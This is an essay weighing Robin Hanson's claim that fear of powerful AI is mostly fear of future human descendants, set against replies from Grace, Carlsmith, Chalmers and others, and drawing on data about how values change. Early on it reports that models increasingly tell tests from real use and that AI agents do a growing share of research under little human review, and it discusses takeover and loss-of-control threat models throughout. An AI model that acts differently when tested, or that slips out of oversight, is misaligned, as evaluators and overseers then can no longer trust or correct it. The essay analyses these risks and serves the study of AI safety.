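# Is the fear of powerful AI only a fear of more capable future humans?

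## What are the two concerns, and what would reducing one to the other mean?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the fear of powerful AI systems is new. The economist Robin Hanson holds that it is mostly old. He argues that later generations have always been more capable than earlier ones and have held different values, and that AI systems would be another such generation. His critics reply that AI systems could gain power much faster than any human generation did, and that even their makers do not understand how they work. The answer matters for policy because many people want governments to slow AI down, while few want governments to stop their great-grandchildren from becoming powerful and strange.

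### The two concerns

The AI concern is that AI systems may soon hold great power that they gained quickly, while nobody understands them well. A version of this is already visible inside the companies that build them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how these companies are passing their own research work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. At the AI company Anthropic, agents led under 1% of research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Monitoring software there flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Its rival OpenAI has warned that humans could become unable to oversee "research processes they no longer understand". Testing models from the outside helps less than it did because, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare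 and colleagues, 2026) notes, they now more often distinguish a test from real use.

The concern about future humans does not depend on machines. People born a century or two from now will probably be able to do far more than we can, and they will want different things. They will then shape the world to suit themselves. Hanson states this concern plainly in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, a 2023 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He expects change to speed up so much that these more powerful successors may share the world with people alive today, who would be the weaker side in any conflict. He uses "descendants" for whatever comes after us and inherits our civilisation, whether biological or artificial. The word helps his case, since most of us are inclined to be generous to our descendants.

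Both concerns draw on the ideas of misalignment and a capability gap. An agent is misaligned when its aims conflict with those of the people it affects or answers to. Writers mostly use the term for AI systems, but a treasurer who embezzles is misaligned with the club in the same sense. A capability gap is how much more one party can achieve than another, whether through intelligence or any other means. In *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) suggest the word "supercapability" because what matters is skill at tasks that bring power, and a system could have that skill without consciousness or humanlike desires. They add that AI systems could also gain power because people hand it to them, or through sheer numbers, since software is easy to copy.

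Value drift is change over time in what a population or lineage of agents cares about, not necessarily for good reasons. Drift is a process, whereas misalignment is a relation between two parties. Several generations of drift can leave the living badly misaligned with what their ancestors wanted, but an AI system can be misaligned without any drift, on the day its makers switch it on.

"Foom" is the field's slang for a very fast rise in one AI system's abilities as it improves itself. An intelligence explosion is broader. AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, so that advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less, and many systems at several companies could bring it about together. A takeover is the seizure of decisive power over everyone else by an AI, a person or a group. Hanson thinks foom, the most dramatic route to a takeover, is implausible, but the AI concern does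 not depend on it. Pistillo and colleagues argue that even without an intelligence explosion, people could lose control of AI development by delegating more and checking less.

### What "it reduces" can mean

If the AI concern reduces to the concern about future humans, it contains nothing the other lacks, so anyone who accepts or dismisses one must do the same with the other. People who say that it reduces could be making any of three claims. The first is that the same premises support both concerns, so an argument for fearing AI systems works just as well with "future humans" in place of "AI". The second is that both concerns are equally serious. The third is that both call for the same response, whether that is strict control or no action.

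Two concerns can rest on the same premises without being equally serious or calling for the same response. Fuel, oxygen and heat explain both a spark and a forest fire, but the forest fire is far more dangerous. Even equally serious problems can need different responses. For example, two infections can kill equally often while only one of them responds to antibiotics.

The premises that the two concerns share settle little, because nearly all of them are matters of degree. *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI, makes this point about the most common argument for existential risk. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or of a drastic loss of influence over the long-run future. According to the paper, whether that argument succeeds depends on how much badly motivated AI there is, how far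 its goals are from ours, how much smarter it is than everyone else and how easily it can destroy things. AI systems and our great-grandchildren could both be more capable than us and want different things, but to very different degrees.

Still, swapping the names in an argument can be useful, as Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, shows in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She sets out the standard case in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals; those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe; and the systems will be able to take control of the future. She then replaces "AI system" with "corporation", and most of the text still applies. Corporations pursue goals, they can do things far beyond any individual, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the aims that humanity would choose. Yet hardly anyone expects corporations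 to end the human race. The argument therefore proves too much, because the same form of reasoning also leads to a conclusion that we reject.

One obvious answer is that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in. Another is that perhaps corporations are not smart enough, or not coherent enough in what they pursue. Grace does not deny any of this, but she demands that the argument about AI mention these things, so that it applies to AI systems and not to corporations. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, makes the same complaint about a recent book on AI doom, with changed human descendants in place of corporations. A reduction of this kind therefore works best as a challenge to the worried party to name the difference, and it fails once they name one that is real and large enough.

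Someone who accepts the challenge and finds the two concerns alike can respond by worrying less about AI or by worrying more about future humans. Grace touches on this when she considers a person for whom a future shaped by anyone else's values would be a huge loss. An AI with slightly different values would be a disaster for that person, but so would most other people, so Grace writes that the person "should worry about more general problems than AI".

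### Different reasons to fear AI

Swapping names tests only one argument at a time. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart gathered ten in AI Impacts' 2024 *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. They warn that the ten often describe the same catastrophe using different concepts and do not rest on independent evidence, so the length of the list doesn't indicate how great the danger is. Still, four of the entries show how much the premises differ.

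According to the "second species" argument, humans dominate other animals because they are better at thinking and coordinating. AI systems will surpass humans in those abilities, the argument goes, and so will dominate them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. The argument does not depend on speed or on how well anyone understands the newcomers, and it would apply equally to a population of greatly enhanced humans. One reply is that strong countries have controlled weak ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually regained independence. This offers some reassurance about extinction, but less about harms short of it. Another reply, in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, is that more intelligent animals do not generally dominate less intelligent ones, as with elephants, which are much cleverer than moths but do not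 rule them.

"Loss of control via speed" has quite different premises. AI may make events move very fast, and people need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response. Without enough time, they make none of the choices that matter, and a future that humans do not steer will probably be bad. The argument does not depend on AI having hostile aims. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* separates four things that might be fast: the actions of AI systems, the development of new AI systems, the arrival of other technologies that AI invents, such as weapons, and the resulting changes in society. The counterarguments are that many technologies speed things up without seeming worth this kind of worry, and that AI will also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them.

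*Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) sets out the "powerful black boxes" argument, which is based on how developers make AI systems. Developers begin with a random system and repeatedly modify it towards the behaviour they want, so they never learn what mechanisms produce that behaviour. Technology that nobody understands is more likely to have unwanted effects, and if it is powerful, those effects may be catastrophic. In response, Grace, Young and Hart observe that drug developers also work largely by trial and error. They add that the argument gives a reason to expect more accidents than usual, but not accidents large enough to threaten humanity.

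In "human non-alignment", the danger comes from people who agree on policy today but, with vastly more power, might choose futures that horrify one another. AI may give some of them that power. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty now. With enough control, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient systems for producing pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to the glory of God, and each would see the other's future as a radical loss. One counterargument is that people might agree after enough reflection. The other is that the same reasoning applies to anything that empowers humans, so it does not show that AI is unusually dangerous. This concern about future humans appears in a list of reasons to fear AI, and it does not depend on value drift, because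 the people in the example are alive at the same time.

The reply that powerful humans raise the same worry therefore applies to some of these arguments more than others. AI Impacts cites corporations in reply to the argument from competent agents with bad goals, cites powerful countries in reply to the second species argument, and makes the reply in its most general form against the argument from human non-alignment. Those three arguments rest on capability gaps and conflicting aims, which human groups plainly have. AI Impacts instead compares AI with other technologies in reply to the arguments about speed and black boxes. A person could accept everything Grace says about corporations and still fear AI because it moves too fast to follow.

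People who discuss AI risk seem to treat such reasons as separate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions on the subject, broke individual speakers' reasoning into chains of cause and effect. On the pessimistic side, it found five chains, from four speakers, in which harm follows because humans cannot recognise, predict or communicate with alien minds. It listed these separately from four chains about a hostile uprising. The counts are very small, so they show only that poor understanding can be a reason for fear on its own.

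### Five factors and a test

Taken together, the arguments and the replies leave five respects in which powerful AI systems might differ from powerful future humans:

- Distance between values: how far the newcomers' aims lie from ours. Grace points out that human values form a region and not a single point, so an AI could miss any one person's values and still land among those of other people.
- Speed: how quickly the newcomers gain power, compared with how quickly everyone else can react.
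- Understanding: how well other people can explain and predict what the newcomers will do.
- Restraints: the laws, property rights, rivals and mutual needs that keep the powerful from doing as they like.
- Whose future counts: whether it is worse in itself for the future to belong to AI systems than to humans.

The list leaves out the capability gap because both concerns already assume a large one. Hanson himself grants some of the differences on it. In Overcoming Bias he names three differences between foom and ordinary change: the successors are made of "metal and math", change comes much faster, and a single dominant AI is less likely than a whole world of agents to respect the property of obsolete humans. Poor understanding is not one of the three. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Lantz, paraphrases a debate in which Hanson tries to find out whether people object to future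 values, to the world those values would produce, or to the speed of the change.

We can test whether a factor matters on its own by varying it, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the danger changes. For example, a small nation might become able to outproduce and outfight everybody else over three centuries, or it might do so in a single year with the same people, values and laws, and while just as familiar to its neighbours. If the neighbours are in more danger in the second case, speed adds to the danger itself; otherwise, it was only a proxy for one of the other factors.

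The worried party needs both a positive result and a difference between AI systems and future humans on the factor in question. Speed, for example, might be deadly in general but would not distinguish the two if human culture is also about to change very fast, as Hanson expects.

The factors also interact. Distant values may do little harm while restraints hold. Grace notes that even particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable, because it wouldn't benefit them. She suspects that such incentives work on a narrower range of values in more capable creatures. So varying the distance between values might change almost nothing where courts are strong and rivals are equal, but a great deal where one party can ignore courts and rivals. The test therefore has to use more than one starting point.

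Whose future counts is a different sort of factor, because changing it affects only how much we judge to have been lost, not what happens. Two people can agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about whose future counts, if one cares that minds of some kind flourish and the other cares about human beings in particular.

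## What is the argument that the two concerns are the same?

Hanson (2012) made the argument in a short response to "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk. Both pieces appeared in the anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*, and a reader later reposted the response online as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Hanson thought Muehlhauser and Salamon had mistaken an old problem for a new one. In his view, their worries depend little on how artificial or intelligent our descendants will be, and follow from the general fact that faster change produces more conflict between generations.

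### Three trends and one changed word

Hanson starts from three long trends. Humanity's total power and capacity has kept growing, which long ago meant larger populations and lately also means higher incomes. This growth has sped up, mostly in a few big transitions from primates to humans, then to farming, then to industry. People's values have also changed, both in what they say and in what they do, and they changed fastest when capacity grew fastest. Many of the early changes in values were genetic, but most of today's are cultural.

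He adds that lifespans have stayed the same or lengthened, so each person now lives through more change than people used to. Suppose, for illustration, that values shift by a fixed amount whenever the economy doubles, and that it doubles every twenty years. Someone who lives to eighty sees four shifts. If growth becomes fifty times faster, the economy doubles about every five months and the same person sees two hundred. Old people have always disliked some of what the young believe, but in the faster world they would live among people as foreign to them as people of the distant future would be to us.

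Hanson then edits a passage from Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter. The passage describes machines that surpass humans in manufacturing, scientific discovery, social charisma, strategy and other areas. Humans could not bargain with these machines, because the machines could produce anything humans had to offer more effectively themselves. Unless someone had specifically programmed an AI to preserve what humans value, it might incidentally destroy those things, and the humans too. Hanson replaces the machines with "descendants" and the humans with "we", and the passage still reads naturally. He thinks the fear in it arises because descendants could have more capacity and different values. Much of the chapter is about when AI will arrive and how likely it is, but he thinks such details are mostly irrelevant to this fear.

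Hanson also used the argument against the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that we should take the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously. In the journal article *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), Hanson agreed that we should expect vastly greater mental capacities within centuries, and conflicts between those with more capacity and those with less. But he thought that anyone could predict this growth by extending historical trends, and that such conflicts are common between generations. He therefore saw little value in Chalmers's added analysis.

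### The 2023 version

In 2023, after ChatGPT had made powerful AI much easier for the public to picture, Hanson restated the argument on his blog with three assumptions. The first is that different cultures can give people very different values and habits. The second is that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change. The third is that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all three are right, our descendants will soon be "unaligned" with us even if nobody builds advanced AI.

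Hanson grants three differences between this default future and foom, but he gives them unequal weight. He dismisses the difference in what the successors are made of, asking whether it can really matter so much. He thinks believers in foom are wrong about how fast change will come. He takes the contrast between one AI and a whole world more seriously, because a world of improved descendants might let obsolete people retire and live off their investments. But he adds that this is far from assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at current rates.

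The last remark makes the human future look worse without making AI look safer. Hanson is calm for a different reason: he thinks that most people have always feared change and would have voted against most past changes had they seen them coming. His example is nuclear energy, which the public pictured unusually vividly fifty years ago and in effect rejected. He suggests that if change has nonetheless been good on the whole, that is partly because most people didn't know what was coming. He fears that a public with a clear view of AI will vote to stop it, then the next big change, and so on until progress ends.

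Hanson accepts that foom would call for a different response. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said that if AI arrived suddenly, in one place, and nobody could influence it afterwards, people would have to act beforehand, and would have to start at once because they could not know when it would come. He called this reasoning perfectly plausible given the scenario, but thought that its supporters overestimated the scenario's probability, because most innovation comes in many small steps. He also doubted that AI was likely to destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would. So his view that the two concerns deserve the same response depends on his forecast being right.

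### The argument step by step

The two versions fit together as follows.

1. Humanity's capacity has grown over the long run, and the growth has sped up. (Empirical.)
2. Values change over time, and change faster when capacity grows faster. (Empirical.)
3. Growth will speed up enormously in the next century or so, even without advanced AI. (Empirical; a forecast.)
4. Lifespans will not shrink to match, so people will live alongside successors who are far more capable than they are and have different values. (Empirical.)
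5. In such a situation the weaker side may lose much of what it values, possibly including its life. (Empirical.)
6. Nothing in premises 1 to 5 mentions whether the successors are biological or artificial. (Not empirical; anyone can check it by reading them.)
7. AI successors have no further feature that would make them much more dangerous than human ones. (Empirical.)

Conclusion: the AI concern reduces to the concern about future humans.

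The argument relies heavily on premise 3, because if growth were slow, nobody would live to meet descendants very different from themselves. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, Chalmers objects that Hanson ignores time. Chalmers had asked how soon there might be minds as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond mice. Hanson answered that culture and the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade, would eventually produce such minds anyway. But three points a decade is only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a human and a mouse. Cultural and economic development is more powerful, but by Hanson's account it took about 100,000 years to produce a gain of that size. He expected the next one to take only centuries, and Chalmers found no argument for such a large speed-up.

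In 2023 Hanson did give a reason to expect much faster growth, which is that past trends and our best theories point to it, but this doesn't explain what would drive it. His most detailed picture of a fast future, the book *The Age of Em*, is about emulations (ems), which are working copies of particular human brains that run on computers. Ems have human psychology, but they are also software. If growth can become fifty times faster only once software does most of the work, it won't happen in a world where ordinary humans are the only successors, and Hanson can't compare AI to an equally fast human future. The comparison would still hold if, say, genetic engineering could raise human abilities fast enough.

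There is also a gap between premises 4 and 5. The three trends give older generations more reason to dislike the values of younger ones, but Muehlhauser and Salamon worried that the newcomers would destroy them. A commenter beneath Hanson's 2012 reply points out that humans have often differed from their ancestors in values, but have not typically had both the ability and the desire to exterminate them. Getting from dislike to destruction requires assuming either that values will move much further than they have before or that whatever now protects the old will fail. Either may happen, but the trends don't show that it will.

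The conclusion depends most on premise 7, which the trends do not support. A reader can easily move from premise 6 to premise 7 without noticing. A snakebite is a puncture wound, so it carries the general dangers of puncture wounds, but a list of those dangers would leave out venom. Similarly, Hanson can describe a danger that AI systems and future humans share without showing that it is the only danger AI systems pose.

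### The charge of a double standard

Hanson's argument can also be read as accusing people who worry about AI of "othering" AIs, or treating them as alien and threatening because they are different. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs it this way in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. In his reconstruction, these people fear future AIs much more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everybody, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson replies that neither belief is true, so the extra fear must be an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

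The accusation rests on how we treat our actual descendants. Many parents hope that their children will outdo them, and nearly all accept that their grandchildren will hold some views they would hate. Parents try to pass on their values, with what Hanson calls modest success, and almost nobody proposes to halt human progress until they fully succeed. He sees the demand for guarantees about AI as an exception to this tolerance, and he thinks it resembles some ugly attitudes. In a 2022 post excerpted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he observes that people have often voiced similar concerns about letting in too many immigrants or giving the young too much freedom to question inherited traditions. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, attributes part of the fear to prejudice against metal minds and part to a fear of change that ignorance makes worse.

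But the charge of a double standard assumes that the two cases are alike in the respects that matter. That is what premise 7 asserts, so the charge can't also be evidence for it. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who, unlike you, likes to murder people. If Bob is about to gain a lot of power, it isn't prejudiced to fear him or to try to stop him. Carlsmith adds that the people most worried about AI, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, generally care about the welfare of digital minds and don't mind that those minds run on silicon, but object to what the AIs would do.

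Carlsmith therefore thinks the real dispute is over Hanson's denial that AIs are more dangerous. Hanson argues that AIs will be more like us than people who worry about AI expect, since people will design them to fill roles that humans now fill, and law and incentives will hold them in check. He also thinks these people underestimate how different future humans will be from us. Carlsmith finds the claims about AIs poorly supported, because a system trained to fit into the human economy need not have human values. He takes the claim about future humans more seriously, though he suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks, for example, would be by us if they thought it over.

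A reader's comment beneath Carlsmith's essay adds that Hanson also objects to treating AIs as one bloc, a point the reconstruction leaves out. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everybody else, but they have never tried, because they don't think of themselves as a group with common interests. AIs might be equally divided. If so, part of the fear does rest on the familiar error of assuming that outsiders are all on the same side.

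When Hanson asked people in 2023 why they feared unaligned AI more than unaligned humans, most told him that humans must still share far more of our values. He complained that they could explain little about why, but this is weak evidence against them, since people are often right about things they explain badly. His stronger reply was that anyone who holds their view must also believe that human descendants will remain far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations, however fast human culture changes. He asked them how sure they were of that.

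### What the substitution needs

Hanson's substitution works only if everything Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote about machines is about as likely to be true of human descendants. Superior ability is easy enough to expect of descendants, given time. It is less certain that the weaker side would have nothing to offer them. In his article on Chalmers, Hanson had suggested that older generations could use ordinary legal contracts to pay younger ones to preserve certain loyalties. Chalmers answers that the power gap between advanced AI and humans would be enormous, unlike the gap between young and old, so humans might have too little to pay with and the AIs might have too little reason to respect the contracts.

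The warning about programming applies least well to descendants. Hanson kept the word "programmed" when he changed the others, so the edited sentence warns that descendants may destroy what we value unless someone has specifically programmed them to preserve it. Nobody programs children to spare their parents, yet nearly all children do. If inherited feelings and a normal upbringing count as programming, then nearly every child already has it and the warning loses its force. Muehlhauser and Salamon feared that a machine would have nothing of the kind unless its makers put it there. A commenter on Hanson's reply argues that an emulation, as a copied brain, brings a person's values with it, whereas the makers of other AI systems must find some way to instil values.

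Hanson can answer that culture supplies much of what makes children kind to the old, and that culture is about to change very fast. That may be true, but then the substitution works only if human values will change enough to remove that kindness, and changing the word in the passage does not show that they will.

Hanson used the same device in 2025 to criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI doom by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As Hanson paraphrases them, training a mind tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances, most things it might want would lead it to kill us, and joyful or valuable states of mind are so rare that its future would contain few of them. He argues that this reasoning would condemn human descendants too. If we divide future creatures, in any way we like, into a small "us" and a big "them", we can't predict what the big group will want,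 so we would have to conclude that it will kill the small one, which nobody accepts about humans.

The challenge works against anyone who claims that we can learn nothing about later wants from training or evolution, because we can predict a good deal about people. It is weaker against someone who thinks only that we can predict people better than AIs. Hanson also disputes the premises. He thinks that joy is probably common, that past training does allow some prediction, and that people might have a long time to reward or correct an AI's behaviour. These are objections to the case for AI doom itself, and they don't depend on comparing AIs with descendants.

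One reader, commenting on the post, drew an analogy to engines. Most ways of banging iron together do not produce a working engine, and random changes to the blueprint will ruin it, but a knowledgeable engineer can improve the design on purpose. In this reader's view, good things survive into the future because beings who enjoy life choose to make more beings who enjoy life. This is a reason to treat deliberate change differently from drift, in both humans and machines. Hanson could accept this and reply that, on his account, nobody has steered human values in the past either.

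The most direct objection to the substitution comes from the reader who reposted Hanson's 2012 reply. This reader grants that Hanson was deliberately redescribing Muehlhauser and Salamon's view to provoke fresh thought, rather than summarising it in terms they would accept. But the reader argues that we could also call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus our "child", and nobody would conclude that we should treat it as we treat our children. Hanson therefore needs a specific argument that AI systems will be like descendants in the ways that matter. If developers can choose between more and less descendant-like systems, he also needs a reason for choosing the more descendant-like ones.

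Hanson has a partial answer. A bomb has no values, so it could not be a successor with "more capacity and differing values", whereas the AI systems that people fear do have aims. That similarity may be enough for an argument about danger, which only requires "descendants" to mean more capable beings who come after us and want different things. But his accusation of a double standard requires more. We tolerate our children's strangeness partly because we love them, partly because their lives matter in their own right, and partly because we can expect them to keep some of what we care about. Any of these reasons might fail to apply to a more capable being that comes after us. None of them applies to a weapon or a virus, which is why nobody feels torn about restraining a virus. To extend our tolerance to AI systems, Hanson has to show that at least some of these reasons would apply to them.

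### "Value totalitarians"

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted more control over an AI's goals than parents have over their children's. They preferred AI with a transparent design and a clearly definable utility function (a formal ranking of outcomes). They also wanted the world to slow its progress towards more capable machines until somebody had worked out how to give them a desirable utility function. They distrusted designs loosely inspired by the brain, or produced by artificial evolution, because these might have no clear "slot" in which to specify goals.

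Hanson calls this value totalitarianism. Political totalitarians are central powers that try to prevent unwanted political change through thorough and detailed control of social institutions. Value totalitarians, by analogy, try to prevent unwanted changes in values by controlling everything that bears on values. Political totalitarians will give up economic growth to keep their grip, and value totalitarians ask everyone to give up growth in capacity until they are sure of theirs. He has several objections:

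- The plan may be impossible. AI with a transparent design would have to be among the earliest and most efficient kinds. Then either every team in the world would have to agree to use good values, or the first successful team would have to use them and stop all the others.
- Even an attempt would put dangerous power in a few hands.
- We teach values to children, but the thought of children so thoroughly indoctrinated that they can no longer question what they learned revolts us.

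After all this he admits that value totalitarianism deserves a place among the responses worth considering.

He also concedes that this particular solution does seem to require AI, although he thinks the underlying conflict has little to do with it. Nobody can write a utility function into a grandchild. So even if AI systems and future humans were equally dangerous, we might have a remedy for AI that we lack for future humans, which counts against treating the two concerns alike.

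The person who reposted Hanson's text gives the standard reply to the complaint about indoctrination. Suppose one way of building AI would produce a system friendly to humans, and an easier way would produce an unfriendly one. If choosing the friendly design is brainwashing, then so is choosing the unfriendly one, because both choices determine what the system will be like. Carlsmith makes the same point with a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to fill the world with paperclips. If you divert the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles, you have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. But he notes that present-day training does not look like creating a mind from scratch, and he thinks it raises much more serious worries about brainwashing. The example of Sally and Bill is a weaker defense when developers repeatedly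 modify a system that already exists.

Carlsmith's main reply accepts Hanson's forecast but rejects the lesson he draws from it. If human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants created a world that we found worthless even after full reflection, that would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to exert more control over human values, and no reason to relax about AI. Hanson often asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like themselves. We are, but Carlsmith thinks this shows little, because almost any beings are glad that they got their own values. Creatures who loved suffering would be equally glad that we had not interfered.

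A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad after reflection. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot use this argument, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. He is left arguing that the Greeks would have been horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should follow their example of leaving the future alone. Carlsmith sees no reason why we should want to do that. He is still uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and believes that those who work on aligning AI should be too.

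The same unease comes up in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, an exchange that the AI researcher Richard Ngo published about his report *AGI safety from first principles*, which develops the second species argument. In it, the philosopher Will MacAskill comes close to Hanson's objection to control. He finds it terrifying to imagine almost any previous generation working out how to make extremely powerful machines do what it wanted, and he doubts that we have done much better at morality. He would rather arrange society to give it the best chance of converging on the right moral views than ensure that "we" control "our" future. Ngo also mentions people who might find a future run by AIs tolerable, seeing its relation to our society as much like our society's relation to that of our great-great-grandparents. Nobody in the exchange, however, claims that fear of AI is just fear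 of future humans.

Jaan Tallinn, another participant, replies that people exaggerate how much their values differ because they consider only a small fraction of what an agent might want. Nearly everyone alive would agree that getting rid of the atmosphere is bad, yet a sufficiently capable AI could have goals that involve doing it. He says continuing our moral progress is worth thinking about but is a detail compared with avoiding extinction. Hanson's label doesn't fit someone who asks only that AI not drive us extinct. We already expect our children not to kill us and enforce that with laws, but we leave them free to disagree with us about nearly everything else.

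## How far would human values change without AI?

Hanson's comparison holds only if our human descendants would want very different things from us even without advanced AI. Hardly anyone denies that human values have changed, but people disagree about whether the changes have been deep and whether they could continue until our descendants had little in common with us.

### Forty years of surveys

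The most systematic measurements come from the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in dozens of countries since 1981. In the Overcoming Bias post *key disputed values*, Hanson called it the best data on differences in values. Researchers often condense the answers into two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival", meaning concern with economic and physical security, to "self-expression", meaning tolerance, gender equality and political participation. A country's scores on the two scales give its position on a map, and repeated surveys show how that position changes.

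Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, traced 40 countries across this map between about 1999 and 2023 to check what language models know about cultural change. Nearly all moved in the same broad direction, towards secular and self-expression values, but only ten clearly moved in a straight line. Six turned sharply back (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), four barely moved, and the other twenty fitted none of these patterns clearly. Countries that moved less than 0.13 units a decade counted as stable. A country moving slightly faster than that, in a straight line, would take about three decades to cover 0.40 units, the average country's distance from the centre of the map. That is real change, but a country could move like this for decades and still be where other countries already are.

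Values vary widely between countries today. *Emancipating Sexuality*, which also uses the World Values Survey, scores 93 societies from 0 to 1 on their acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. Bangladesh scores 0.03 and Denmark 0.67. Hanson can fairly cite such gaps as evidence that human values are flexible. They also show that people can disagree deeply about sex and family without trying to destroy each other.

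Individual survey questions show less change than the map does. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, followed 56 questions in eight countries from 1981 to 2020 and found that answers to most of them hardly changed. Homosexuality was the only subject on which opinion changed a lot in country after country. *Explaining Societal Shifts in Victim Blaming and Perpetrator Culpability for Sexual Violence* cites survey figures showing that in Britain, since 1983, acceptance of homosexuality has risen by 50% and support for traditional gender roles has fallen by 39%. These are the first examples people think of when they consider recent moral change, but they are not typical.

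Surveys may understate how much values change, because researchers can track only the questions that somebody thought to ask in 1981, which leaves out newer concerns. They may also overstate it, because a question that everybody answers the same way is of little use to a survey, so the values that people everywhere share are probably missing too.

### Do people change their minds, or do new people replace them?

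A population's values can shift because adults change their minds or because older people die and people who grew up in different conditions take their place. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement. A cohort is everyone born at about the same time.

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions three times, about two years apart. If people durably change their minds, their second and third answers should resemble each other more than their first and third do. If their views are settled and their answers vary only temporarily, the time between answers should make no difference to how similar they are. Vaisey and Kiley compared these two models in 536 tests covering 183 questions, most of them asked of three separate groups. The settled-views model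 fitted better in 71% of the tests and the durable-change model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three items showed durable change in all three groups: reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to a bar.

But adults' values do shift over decades, too slowly for a four-year study to catch most of the change. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) examined 283 questions put to Americans between 1972 and 2018. Among people born around the same time, later answers were more liberal than earlier ones on 51% of the questions and more conservative on 11%.

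Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey estimated how much of the change came from replacement. They first predicted people's answers from year of birth alone, then let each cohort's average also change over time, and divided the variation that the first model explained by the variation that the second did. A result near 1 means replacement accounts for nearly all the change. For American views on homosexuality the figure was about 0.67, so adults who changed their minds mattered too. In general, the harder a subject was to talk about, the more its change depended on replacement. Abortion in the United States doesn't fit this pattern well. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds little difference between generations and larger swings between periods. Views became more conservative in the 1980s, moved back in the 1990s, turned sharply conservative again in the early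 2000s, and have become more liberal since.

This bears on Hanson's premise that values change faster when economies grow faster. People are born, grow up and die at much the same pace however fast the economy grows. If values change mainly as one generation replaces another, faster growth can speed up that change only by making each generation differ more from the last. Hanson describes one way this could happen in *Staying Like Foragers*, on Overcoming Bias, where he says that gathering young elites together in schools created youth cultures that have driven rapid change in core values for a century. But a fiftyfold acceleration would need enormous gaps between parents and children, or adults who revise their views far more readily than these Americans did.

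### Foragers, farmers and wealth

Hanson attributes long-run change to cultural selection. Humans copy one another's habits, and groups whose habits suit their circumstances grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. A habit can spread this way even if nobody understands why it works or chooses it for a good reason.

For most of our past, people lived as foragers in small mobile bands. According to the anthropology Hanson relies on, members of a band joined forces against anybody who tried to dominate them, and settled problems by talking until they agreed, though a reader of his post asks how anybody could know this. Later, farmers needed to work hard, obey, defend their land and have many children, and religion and honour helped to make them do it. Since the industrial revolution, wealth has weakened the pressures that kept people acting like farmers, and Hanson thinks we have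 partly reverted to foragers' ways. We travel, make art, vote and have more sexual partners, and we worship less and have fewer children. He thinks we still act like farmers in our jobs, where we accept ranking and orders that foragers would have hated.

The surveys give this account some support. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, an early statement of the idea on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that the contrast between foragers and farmers roughly matches the difference between rich and poor countries in the World Values Survey. The account also explains some reversals. Daryani and colleagues cite research showing that several Soviet successor states moved back towards survival and traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s, as should happen if wealth had been suppressing farmer values.

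Hanson's own test is less convincing. He asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and to classify each as a move towards forager or farmer ways. Of the changes the models could classify, 37% moved towards forager ways in 1400–1726, 59% in 1726–1826, 65% in 1826–1926, and 89% in 1926–2026. The rise fits his theory, but the same models both chose and classified the changes, and classifying a change such as mass schooling leaves plenty of room for judgement. Peace is also a difficulty for the theory. Hanson expected reversion to bring less war and cruelty, but a commenter on the early post, citing the psychologist Steven Pinker, objects that the distant past was much more violent than the present, so a return to forager values should make us more violent.

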